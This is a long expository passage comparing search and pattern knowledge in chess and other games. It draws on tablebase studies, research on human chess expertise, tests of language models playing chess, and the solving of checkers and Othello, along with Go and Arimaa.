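Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program has to build the tables for those positions first. The round in which it marks a position also shows how far away the mate is. During a game, the program only has to look up the position after each legal move. This is Shannon's dictionary for a small part of chess, and the same method has solved some smaller games completely. The public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, so they don't include the Penrose position, which has 17.

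Tablebases also let researchers count a program's mistakes exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, had Leela choose a move in 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, all of which offered at least one move that would spoil the result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong network and a weak one from early in the same training run. Adding up their results gives these totals:

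| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 | 171,949 |
| Strong | 47,586 | 714 |

The strong network made a mistake in about one position in 435 without search, and in about one in 29,000 with 400 searches per move. Even without search, it made far fewer mistakes than the weak network did with search.

Search removed about 92% of the weak network's mistakes and 98.5% of the strong network's, so it worked better with better knowledge to guide it. In endgames with a queen against a rook, search corrected every mistake except some in positions where mate was many plies away. Every position counts equally in these figures, including many that would hardly ever arise in a game.

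### When more search makes a decision worse

Search can also replace a correct first choice with a wrong one. Haque and colleagues found an example in which each side has only a king and a pawn. White wins by advancing the pawn at once, and Leela's policy gave that move a slightly higher probability (0.356) than a king move that only draws (0.348). But the value network scored the king move higher, and Leela chose it with up to 1,600 searches. It needed about 2,700 searches to settle on the winning move.

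Around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some artificial games, deeper minimax search can make decisions steadily worse, which he called pathology. One such game uses a board filled at random with ones and zeros. The players take turns dividing the board and discarding part of it until one square is left, and the number on that square decides the winner.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. The results at the end of the game are random, in proportions that make 38% of positions lost at every level. The evaluation function is wrong 5% of the time, independently in each position. A lost position leads to two positions that are won for the opponent, and misjudging either one makes it look won, which has a chance of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. In a won position with only one winning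 move, the search fails if it misjudges that move and judges the other correctly, a chance of 4.75%. If both moves win, it fails only if it misjudges both, a chance of 0.25%. Averaged over all positions, the error rate rises from 5% with no search to 6.0% with a one-ply search and 7.3% with a two-ply search.

Chess programs usually play better with each extra ply of search, so chess must differ from these games. Nau thought the difference was that neighbouring positions in ordinary games tend to have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead usually has many winning moves, and search goes wrong only if it misjudges all of them. Deeper search helped in a version of the board-dividing game where neighbouring positions had related values. Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, pointed to traps, where a line ends in checkmate and the search gets an exact result instead of an estimate. The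 sudden losses that make chess dangerous for UCT therefore also help make deep full-width search reliable.

Having many winning moves protects a program from evaluation errors only if those errors differ from position to position. In a fortress, the evaluation function makes the same error in every position the search reaches, so the search cannot correct it.

### What to look for in a position

Checks, captures and direct threats favour search because they leave few sensible replies and soon lead to a result or a clear change in material. An exposed king or an undefended piece makes such moves more likely. A player who calculates better therefore has a reason to seek complicated positions.

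Knowledge helps more than search when pawns are locked, when pieces have no useful moves, and when an advantage takes more moves to matter than the search can look ahead. In another game that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Leela trapped one of Stockfish's rooks behind pawns. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score began to favour Leela only several moves later.

The effect of the number of pieces is less clear. With seven or fewer pieces, a tablebase can make both search and knowledge unnecessary. With many pieces, search has more lines to examine, which *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives as the likely reason some computer-generated puzzles take Stockfish so long. But a short forced line can still decide a crowded position, and then a deeper search will find it.

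If a program's score changes sharply as it searches deeper, the position probably contains tactics and more search is worthwhile. A steady score is harder to interpret, because the evaluation may be right, or it may be wrong in the same way throughout the search. If the score still has one side several pawns ahead after dozens of moves without a capture or a pawn move, a fortress is the more likely explanation.

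## Do people and language models play chess by calculating or by recognising?

A chess master examines perhaps a few dozen positions before choosing a move, while Stockfish examines that many in well under a thousandth of a second. But Braun's network gained about 800 Elo points from its first 100 searches, so even a small amount of calculation could separate a grandmaster from a club player.

Nearly everyone accepts that chess players both recognise and calculate, but psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which accounts for most of the difference in strength. One view is that strong players have stored so many patterns that good moves come to mind at once. The other is that they look further ahead than weaker players or check their ideas more carefully.

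### What strong players see

In 1946 Adriaan de Groot, whose record of a master's thinking Shannon had used, published his main study, which later appeared in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. He gave one position to five grandmasters and five experts, strong players well below grandmaster level, and wrote down what they said as they analysed it. On average, the grandmasters considered about 35 moves and the experts about 31, and the deepest line in both groups was just under seven plies. The grandmasters chose better moves and took about ten minutes, compared with thirteen for the experts. They looked at hardly more moves and no further ahead, so they must have been looking at better moves.

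De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters replaced nearly every piece, and weaker players far fewer. William Chase and Herbert Simon added a control to this experiment in *Perception in Chess* (1973). They showed each position for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner. With about 25 pieces from a real game, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. With the pieces in random places, all three placed only three or four correctly. The master had a better memory for arrangements that occur in chess, but not a better memory in general.

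Chase and Simon also timed the players as they rebuilt the positions. The players placed pieces in quick bursts and paused for two seconds or more between them. The pieces within a burst usually belonged together, such as a castled king and its pawns. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

The experiment tested only one master, but others have repeated its main result many times. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the later studies and found that strong players remember slightly more than weaker players even from random positions. This fits the theory quite well, since a few familiar patterns will appear in random positions by chance.

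Remembering a position is different from choosing a move, however. Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds (1982) showed players of different strengths scrambled positions for a few seconds. The stronger players remembered no more than the weaker ones, but they chose better moves when they were free to analyse the same positions, even though stored patterns should have helped them very little.

De Groot's finding about depth also depends on the position he used, because a grandmaster has no reason to look 15 plies ahead if seven are enough. When Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet (2004) gave a few players harder problems, the stronger players searched more moves and looked much further ahead than the weaker ones.

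### Playing with less time

Time limits offer a better test, because recognition is much faster than calculation. If strong players rely mainly on recognition, they should lose little strength when they have to hurry. If they rely mainly on calculation, they should play much worse, and the gap between strong and weak players should shrink.

Gobet and Simon (1996) studied matches in which Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, usually four to eight. He performed at a rating of about 2650, roughly 100 points below his tournament level. Gobet and Simon considered this a small drop given how little time he had for each game, and concluded that recognition contributes much more to his skill than looking ahead.

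The results for chess programs make that conclusion doubtful. With four to eight games in progress, Kasparov had between a quarter and an eighth of his usual time for each, a loss of two or three doublings. His loss of 100 points therefore works out to about 33 to 50 points per doubling. Stockfish 8 gained an average of 52 points per doubling in hippke's tests, and Houdini gained 68 in the largest of Laskos's matches. Those programs depend heavily on search, and Kasparov's loss is close to what one would expect of a player who does too. A small number of matches also cannot measure that loss precisely.

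Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count errors in hundreds of games that 23 grandmasters had played at both normal tournament speed and rapid speed, with about 25 minutes per player in the rapid games. The grandmasters made 5.0 serious errors per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.9 in the rapid ones, and their errors in the rapid games were also larger. In rapid games played blindfold, where the players could not see the pieces, the rate was 7.6, which was not reliably different from ordinary rapid play.

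The grandmasters made over a third more serious errors in rapid games. This is a large relative increase but a small absolute one, at one extra error in about 550 moves, or one every 14 games if each game has 40 moves. Chabris and Hearst thought that recognition and calculation both mattered and that arguing over which was dominant was perhaps fruitless.

Bruce Burns (2004) studied blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in the players' normal ratings. Burns took this as evidence that fast processes such as recognition explain most differences in skill.

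A correlation shows that nearly the same players do best at both speeds, but not whether they calculate or recognise patterns. Programs that only search would also produce a high correlation, because those that search most efficiently for three minutes are usually also the best over five seconds. People who are good at recognising patterns may also be good at calculating, and a strong player can still look a few plies ahead in blitz.

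Burns also found that a lack of time evens out differences between players, but less so among strong players. Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas (2007) disputed the second part. They found that, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches, players' ratings predicted the result less well when the players had less time, and that this was as true of strong players as of weak ones. If strong players relied more on recognition, hurrying should have affected them less.

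### First thoughts and considered ones

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked experts and weaker tournament players to think aloud about positions that had a clear best move. They used a chess program to score the first move each player mentioned and the move the player finally chose. In both groups, the final moves were better than the first ones on easy and hard problems, so even the experts gained from thinking longer. The experts' first moves were also better than those of the weaker players, because recognition gave the experts a better starting point.

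These were tactical problems, in which calculation is especially useful, so the benefit is probably smaller in quiet positions. Players also do not always use their extra time well. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with two wins, a well-known checkmating pattern and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found only the familiar win. They said they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar win. When that win was not available, players of the same strength found the shorter one.

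The moves that grandmasters make quickly tend to be better. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 tournament games between players rated at least 2500, who had at least two hours each. They left out the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and used Stockfish to score the rest. Players took longer when a position was complicated or the best move was hard to tell from the second best, but faster moves were still better after allowing for this and for the time left on the clock.

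That does not mean that a player should think less. Players decide when to stop, and they stop early when they see the right move at once. A long think often means that the player did not understand the position, and no measure of the position's complexity can fully capture that. Sunde and colleagues also found that, among moves that took equally long, those made with more time left on the clock were better. So the field data can be reconciled with Moxley's experiment. Thinking longer improves a player's choice in a given position, but players think longest in the positions they find hardest.

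The same team had earlier tried to separate human judgement from calculation more directly. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared over 100,000 moves by players of this level with those of a chess program restricted to about human strength, and used a far stronger program to score both. When the players moved quickly, they were more likely to choose a different move from the restricted program, and their moves tended to be better, probably because they sometimes recognised a good move from experience that a program of similar strength would have missed. This is some of the best evidence for recognition in real games, although it cannot show what the players were thinking.

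Chess is too complicated for researchers to work out from a player's moves how far that player looked ahead. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay*, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game still has about 10¹⁶ possible positions. They wrote a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, searches the most promising moves first, and sometimes overlooks a feature. They adjusted the program until it chose moves like a particular person's, and used its search depth to estimate how far that person looked ahead.

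Players searched deeper as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app. They also overlooked fewer features. The estimate of depth assumes that the program fairly describes how people think, but the program also predicted how long people took and where they looked. Looking further ahead can therefore be part of becoming an expert, but it may matter less in chess, where there are far more patterns to learn.

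### How much does general intelligence help?

A player could be good at both recognising and calculating because of general intelligence, or because of years spent on chess. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2016) combined the results of 19 studies with nearly 1,800 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between cognitive ability and chess skill, which means that cognitive ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. If the same correlation held for IQ in a group whose ratings had a standard deviation of 300 points, a player with an IQ 15 points higher than another's would be rated about 70 points higher on average.

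Intelligence correlated more strongly with chess skill among weaker players. For fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation was 0.32 in groups without official ratings and 0.14 in groups with them. It was also 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults. One explanation is that intelligence helps people learn the game, and that knowledge of chess matters more later.

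Another possible explanation is restricted range. If most people who reach a high level are intelligent, they differ less in intelligence than people in general, and a smaller spread lowers the correlation even if intelligence matters just as much. The standard correction is

r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the restricted group and u is the spread of ability in the general population divided by the spread in that group. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population and 10 among rated players, u is 1.5 and a correlation of 0.14 becomes 0.21. With a standard deviation of 7.5, it becomes 0.27. So restricted range could account for much of the difference between rated and unrated players, but only if rated players are much more alike in ability than people in general.

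Practice can hide the effect of intelligence in a similar way. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) studied 57 children who played chess. Practice mattered most, but the more intelligent children were also stronger players. Among the best 23, intelligence was no longer positively correlated with playing strength, and the correlation was, if anything, slightly negative. The less intelligent children in this group had practised more, as one would expect, since they had needed the extra practice to become strong enough to be in it.

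The correlation between intelligence and playing strength does not always disappear among experienced adults. Roland Grabner, Elsbeth Stern and Aljoscha Neubauer (2007) found a correlation of about 0.35 in 90 Austrian tournament players. Intelligence is clearly useful in chess, but nobody becomes a master without years of practice, and among people who have practised that long, a difference in intelligence is a poor guide to who will win.

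### General-purpose language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, allow a different version of this test. They can do many kinds of intellectual work, and their developers did not build them to play chess, but their training data probably includes a great many games because the internet is full of them. The useful distinction is therefore between general-purpose models and models trained specifically to play chess.

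Until recently, most general-purpose models could hardly finish a game. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, won 45% of their games on average. The others won 0.7% and forfeited 72% by failing to give a valid move or command. The strongest model tested against a real chess program, OpenAI's o3 with its reasoning set to low, reached a rating of about 758 on the chess.com scale.

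Newer models are much stronger. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen played three general-purpose models against eight chess programs of different strengths, four games against each. They also tested QUEEN, a language model they had trained to play chess. The table gives the ratings on the Lichess scale. The figure for Leela's network, which QUEEN contains, comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

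| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network, without search | 2,987 |
| Stockfish, 3,000 positions per move | 2,838 |
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2,730 |
| QUEEN | 2,697 |
| Stockfish, 1,000 positions per move | 2,597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| Stockfish, 100 positions per move | 2,085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

With only 32 games per model, the margin of error is roughly 170 points either way, so Gemini may not be better than Sol. Both would beat most casual players but are far below grandmaster level.

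They are also far weaker than an ordinary chess program. Stockfish on a phone can examine 1,000 positions in a small fraction of a second, and with that much search it should take about 91% of the points against Gemini. With 3,000 positions, it should take more than 97%. In normal use a phone would search for several seconds per move, so the real gap is well over 600 rating points, although the experiment did not include an engine searching that much. A single game by Sol at its high reasoning setting often cost more than $15.

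The figures of 758 and 2,201 come from different scales and different tests, so the gap of over 1,400 points between them does not measure how much language models improved in about a year. Doroshenko (2026), writing in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April, quoted a list that put Gemini 3.1 Pro at only 1,869.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the progress because its tournament included both o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, the version before 3.1. Each pair of the 11 models played 40 games, and Gemini 3 Pro came out 316 points above o3. Part of the remaining difference must come from the different scales and from running o3 at its low setting in the earlier test.

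The same project shows that chess strength does not closely follow ability in other games. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess but lost money at two-player poker and finished eighth of ten. GPT-5.2 won the poker tournament by a clear margin and came fourth in chess. Claude Opus 4.5 was fourth in poker and eighth in chess, more than 1,000 points behind Gemini. If a single general ability decided how well models play, the two rankings should look more alike. But the models were trained on different data, and nobody outside the companies knows how much chess each model's data contained.

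### Losing track of the board

In *Game Arena*, the models received the position and the earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves. A model that gave an illegal or unreadable move got three more attempts at that move before it lost the game. Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer than 0.2 extra attempts per game, so the strongest models now rarely give such moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 regularly needed more than five per game, and often more than ten.

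In games with many such failures, only about 10 to 20% of them came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. One common failure later in the game was to ignore a check and suggest a move that left the king under attack.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that models give more illegal moves as positions become less like those they could have learned from. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 still gave illegal moves in about a third of the positions in one comparison, against three quarters for the much older GPT-3.5. Chase and Simon's master similarly lost his advantage when the pieces were placed at random. But even a beginner who can see the board rarely plays illegal moves as often as GPT-5 did.

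A player has to keep track of the position to look ahead. The grandmasters in Chabris and Hearst's study could do this almost as well blindfold as with a board in sight. A language model receives the current position as text, but it has to work out every later position, and one misplaced piece can spoil the rest of its analysis.

Longer reasoning helps language models play chess. When Kolasani and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to medium, blunders fell from 11.2% to 4.2% of its moves, and moves that were Stockfish's first choice rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the extra computation, as it does when a chess program searches for longer.

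The extra text isn't necessarily accurate calculation, though. On 1,000 puzzles, Bhaskar and colleagues checked both the first move a model recommended and the whole line it predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was good enough in 82.5% of the puzzles, but the whole line was free of mistakes in only 66.9%. So in about one puzzle in six, it chose an acceptable move but got the continuation wrong. It may have recognised the right idea without being able to work it out, or it may have been lucky.

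### Language models trained on chess

Networks trained only on chess can reach grandmaster level on Lichess without search, so a lack of explicit search alone does not explain why general-purpose models play weakly. Getting a language model to play well while explaining its moves in words has been harder.

*Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt, C1-4B. Much of the earlier work on such models used separate puzzles instead of whole games. In tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, C1-4B made an acceptable first move in 43% of the puzzles but lost all 32 of its games. A puzzle asks for a good move in one position, and the solver knows there is something to find. In a game, a player must find dozens of acceptable moves in a row, and a single blunder can undo all the others. Even Gemini, which chose an acceptable move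 in 89% of ordinary positions, would make four or five mistakes in 40 moves at that rate.

QUEEN takes another approach. It joins a small general-purpose language model to Leela's chess network, so that the language model can use the network's internal description of the position. The researchers trained it in three steps:

1. They taught the connection between the two networks to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces stand on a given line, first for the current position and then for positions up to eight moves later.
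2. They trained the combined model on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, each with a recommended move.
3. They had the model analyse a position and the positions after three promising moves, merged those analyses into one explanation, and trained the model on the result. Stockfish helped to remove bad examples. They repeated this step seven times.

After the first step, the model correctly answered 96% of the hardest questions, such as which pieces attack a square after several more moves. With the right training, a language model can therefore learn to keep track of the board. During the third step, which is close to AlphaZero's method, QUEEN's rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697.

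Novaknown drew attention to a version without the chess network, which had a rating of only 514. The researchers removed the network at an early stage, when the complete model was rated 1,782, so the fair comparison is with that rating rather than 2,697. They gave a rating of 514 to a model that lost every game, so it is a poor measure of how weak the model was. A version that kept the chess network but skipped the first step of training did just as badly, so the language model needed both the network's knowledge of chess and practice in reading it.

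In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela's in 54%, so it does not merely repeat the network's first choice. It plays about 290 points below the network playing alone. It is also better at choosing a move than at explaining what comes next. In ordinary positions, 97% of its recommended moves were acceptable, but only 67% of the lines it gave were free of mistakes.

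## How does the balance change with the size of the game?

In tic-tac-toe, a program can search every line to the end, so it needs no knowledge beyond the rules. In Go, where two players surround territory with stones, no conceivable computer could do the same. Chess lies between the two. To some extent, search matters less and knowledge matters more as games get larger, but several games don't fit this pattern, so size alone doesn't decide the balance.

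### Two measures of size

State-space complexity is the number of different positions that can arise in a game. Game-tree complexity is an estimate of how many move sequences a program must examine to determine the game's value. Researchers usually calculate it by raising the average number of legal moves per position to the power of the average number of plies in a game. Chess has about 35 moves per position and 80 plies per game, which gives 35⁸⁰, or roughly 10¹²³.

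A game's tree can be far larger than its number of positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The board game Nine Men's Morris has about 10¹⁰ positions but a game tree of about 10⁵⁰.

Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, called a game weakly solved if someone has a practical strategy that achieves the game-theoretic value from the starting position against any opponent, and strongly solved if someone has such a strategy for every legal position. The complexity figures below come from Tsan-sheng Hsu (2024), in *Two-Player Perfect Information Games*, except those for tic-tac-toe, which are exact counts of positions and complete games.

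| Game | Positions | Game tree | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 255,168 | Strongly: draw |
| Connect Four | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | Strongly: first player wins |
| Checkers | 10²¹ | 10³¹ | Weakly, in 2007: draw |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | Weakly, by a 2023 claim: draw |
| Chess | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ | No |
| Shogi | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ | No |
| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ | No |

These are rough estimates. The figure for Go is 3³⁶¹, the number of arrangements possible when each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, and only about one in a hundred of those arrangements is legal. Shannon's figure for chess was 10⁴³, a thousand times lower than the one here. Errors of that size hardly matter when the games differ in size by factors of billions.

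### Which games can a computer solve?

In their survey *Games Solved*, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) used the two measures to sort games into four groups:

| | Small game tree | Large game tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Few positions** | Any method can solve it (Connect Four) | Only brute force might (Nine Men's Morris) |
| **Many positions** | Only knowledge might (Go-Moku) | No current method can (chess, Go) |

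If a game has few enough positions, a program can work backwards from the end of the game and store the result of every position, as programs do for chess endgames. The number of possible move sequences then no longer matters. Ralph Gasser solved Nine Men's Morris mainly this way in the 1990s, with a database of about 7.7 billion positions.

Go-Moku, or five in a row on a 15-by-15 board, has about 10¹⁰⁵ positions, far too many to store. But a player who gets four in a row threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has to block. Allis wrote a program that looked for chains of such threats, which leave the opponent very few replies, and proved that the first player wins. According to Heule and Rothkrantz's *Solving games*, the proof required storing a strategy for only 138,790 positions.

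Games solved since 2002 mostly fit the scheme. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) lists the main ones. John Romein and Henri Bal solved awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, by computing all 889 billion positions on 144 processors. Geoffrey Irving solved Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating quarters, by computing about 3 × 10¹⁵ positions on a supercomputer. Checkers and Othello also have relatively few positions and took an enormous amount of computing to solve. Nobody has solved chess, shogi or full-size Go.

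But the scheme sets no boundary between "few" and "many", which makes it hard to refute. It is also a poor guide to how hard a game is to solve. Heule and Rothkrantz point out that Qubic, a three-dimensional version of tic-tac-toe with four in a row, is larger than awari by both measures. Yet Oren Patashnik solved Qubic in 1980, more than 20 years before anyone solved awari. Qubic has 192 symmetries, which reduce the 249,984 ways to play the first three moves to seven. It also has forcing threats like those in Go-Moku, so the proof had to store only 2,929 positions.

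Heule and Rothkrantz therefore prefer to ask how small a proof the available techniques can produce. Proof size explains the cases better but is less useful for prediction, because people usually have to work on a game for years to learn how small its proof can be.

### Checkers and the limits of deeper search

Checkers has only about three legal moves per position on average, partly because captures are compulsory, so Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook could search deeply. In 1992 it looked at least 19 plies ahead on average when it played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who had lost only five games since 1950. Tinsley won the match with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

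*A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993), written after the match, argued that searching deeper eventually stops being worth the extra computing, and that checkers programs were close to that point. Its evidence was anecdotes from the match, but the details support the argument. Three of Chinook's four losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. Tinsley could correctly judge some positions whose solution lay more than 60 plies ahead. With three moves per position and perfect move ordering, searching 60 plies instead of 19 would take over a billion times as much computing, so a somewhat faster machine would not have helped.

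Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991), in *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, called knowledge Chinook's Achilles' heel, but thought that its endgame databases, which store the exact result of each position, went a long way towards making up for it. By 1994 the databases covered 148 billion positions. A checkers game starts with 24 pieces, and exchanges remove them quickly, so Chinook's search often reached the databases within ten moves of the start and found the result of the game. Chess tablebases rarely help so early, because a typical middlegame has far more pieces than they cover.

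In the 1994 rematch, Chinook searched at least two plies deeper than in the first match, had larger databases and stored about 12 times as many openings. After six draws, Tinsley withdrew because of his health. The rematch therefore cannot show which change helped most, or even whether Chinook had become the better player.

In 2007 the same group proved that perfect play leads to a draw (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, *Checkers Is Solved*). They computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until every necessary line reached a known result. Those are only about one in 13 million of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The search could skip most of the others because, as in alpha-beta search, it needed to find only one good move for the side trying to hold the draw, and because different lines often led to the same position.

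### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any enemy discs they trap in a line. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims that it too is a draw. He proceeded in stages:

1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as the same, and had a strong program called Edax estimate the result of each.
2. From these he chose 2,587 positions whose results, if the estimates were right, would prove that the game is a draw.
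3. He proved those results by having Edax search about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to the end of the game.

Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed Takizawa reports, this would have taken one processor core running at 3 gigahertz about 1,300 years. But these were only about one in seven billion of the positions in Othello. The game-tree complexity of Othello, about 10⁵⁸, greatly overstates the work that solving it required. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to reach about 10²⁹ end positions in a tree of that size if it never recognised a position it had already seen.

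Takizawa published the programs and data, and both Müller and Tsan-sheng Hsu list Othello as solved. The claim still depends on a very long computation by one researcher. He considers a hardware error that changes the result extremely unlikely, because nearly all the machines used error-correcting memory, but such memory does not rule out a mistake in the software. He also says the solution only just counts as solving the game, because it guarantees at least a draw but does not guarantee that the program will exploit an opponent's mistake.

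Playing Othello well took far less computing than solving it. The program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0 in 1997. A proof has to refute every terrible-looking move that a player can ignore. Much of Takizawa's computation went into positions in which one side already had a clear advantage. Edax took unusually long on some of these, and Takizawa suspects that its evaluation function is unreliable in positions that rarely occur in real games.

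Müller gives the same reason for the limited use of neural networks in solving games. Networks let a player search a narrow tree, but a solver must consider every move by the losing side, and it has to run a slow network on a huge number of positions that nobody would ever reach.

Takizawa speculates that chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, though solving it might require a theoretical breakthrough. Chess has about 10¹⁸ times as many positions as Othello. If a proof for chess had to examine the same share of positions as the Othello proof did, it would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computing.

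### Shogi is larger than chess, but search still worked

In shogi, a player can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so the number of pieces in play does not shrink steadily towards an endgame that a program could look up. The number of legal moves also tends to rise as the game goes on. Shogi averages about 90 moves per position and its games are longer than chess games, so it is much larger by both measures.

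Programs took longer to master shogi than chess, but they did so with alpha-beta search. In 2006 Kunihito Hoki's Bonanza won the computer shogi championship with an evaluation function whose weights it had learned from games between strong players. Other programmers copied the method, and in 2017 a program called Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, who held one of the game's major titles. Shogi's size made good knowledge more valuable, but did not make alpha-beta search impractical.

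### Why alpha-beta search failed in Go

Go offers about 250 legal moves per position, so looking six plies ahead produces 250⁶ lines, about 130,000 times as many as in chess with 35 moves. Alpha-beta search narrows this gap because it does not examine every line. With perfect move ordering, it would need about 31 million end positions for six plies in Go and about 86,000 in chess, a factor of about 360. With 31 million evaluations, a chess program could complete eight plies, so the extra moves would reduce a Go program's search depth by a little over two plies. In practice, imperfect move ordering makes the reduction larger.

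Programmers also had no good evaluation function for Go. Counting the pieces in chess gives a rough idea of who is winning, but Go stones are all alike, and the result depends on which groups will survive and who will control each area. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Working out whether a group can reach that state may require looking dozens of plies ahead. An evaluation function for Go would therefore have to work out much of what programmers wanted to leave to search.

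Go on a nine-by-nine board has 81 points and fewer than 10³⁹ positions, which is fewer than chess has. Alpha-beta programs from around 2000 still played it weakly, which suggests that judging positions was at least as large an obstacle as the number of moves.

### Sampling and learned networks

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a program that judged a Go position by playing the rest of the game many times with largely random moves and counting how often each side won. The program needed no evaluation function because the rules determine the score of a finished game. In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined this kind of sampling with a growing tree of moves and called the result Monte Carlo tree search.

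Random games give useful information in Go because a player who securely holds more territory will win most of them. Averaging their results is less misleading than in chess, where shallow traps are common. But Go also has sequences in which a single reply decides the outcome, especially in fights over whether a group survives, and programs that relied on sampling continued to play these poorly.

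Go programs improved rapidly by the standards of the field. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, the best played like ordinary club players in 2008, reached 1 dan, the lowest expert grade for amateurs, in 2010, and reached 3 dan in 2011. They were still well below the best professionals.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo closed that gap with learned knowledge. It learned first from 30 million examples of expert play and then from games against itself (Epstein, 2022, *Playing for More than the Win*). Like AlphaZero after it, it learned both a policy and a way to evaluate positions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0 in May 2017.

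AlphaGo had features specific to Go, although Epstein writes that it had none. DeepMind's 2016 paper lists inputs that people had chosen, such as how many empty points adjoin each group of stones. The later AlphaGo Zero did without these inputs and learned only from self-play.

DeepMind's papers also report how well its programs played without search. In 2016, AlphaGo's policy network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, a good program that simulated 100,000 games for each move. So in Go, learned knowledge could beat a large amount of search. But search still added a great deal to the best knowledge available. On DeepMind's rating scale, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol scored 3,739. These ratings come from games between related programs, which may exaggerate the differences, but a gap of more than 2,000 points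 is still strong evidence that search remains important in a very large game.

In the 1991 discussion published by Levinson and colleagues, David Wilkins hoped that Go would encourage work on learning. AlphaGo justified that hope, but it succeeded without the explicit planning he had expected.

### Arimaa, a game designed to defeat search

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the computer engineer Omar Syed designed Arimaa, a game meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. It uses a chess board and pieces. Each player tries to get one of eight weak pieces, called rabbits, to the far side, and stronger pieces can push and pull weaker ones. Each player chooses one of almost 65 million starting arrangements, so a program cannot rely on memorised openings.

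Search is difficult mainly because a player can make up to four steps in each turn, distributed among the pieces in any way. This gives about 17,000 possible turns in a typical position, nearly 70 times as many as in Go. One turn by each side produces about 300 million possible sequences. Syed offered a prize of $10,000 for a program that could beat strong human players on ordinary hardware by 2020.

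David Wu's program Sharp won the prize in 2015, taking seven of nine games against three players. It used alpha-beta search, and Wu had trained it on games between strong players to rank the possible turns, so that it could examine likely ones first and spend less time on the rest. Its win showed how far knowledge about which turns to examine can extend search, even in a game designed to make search fail.

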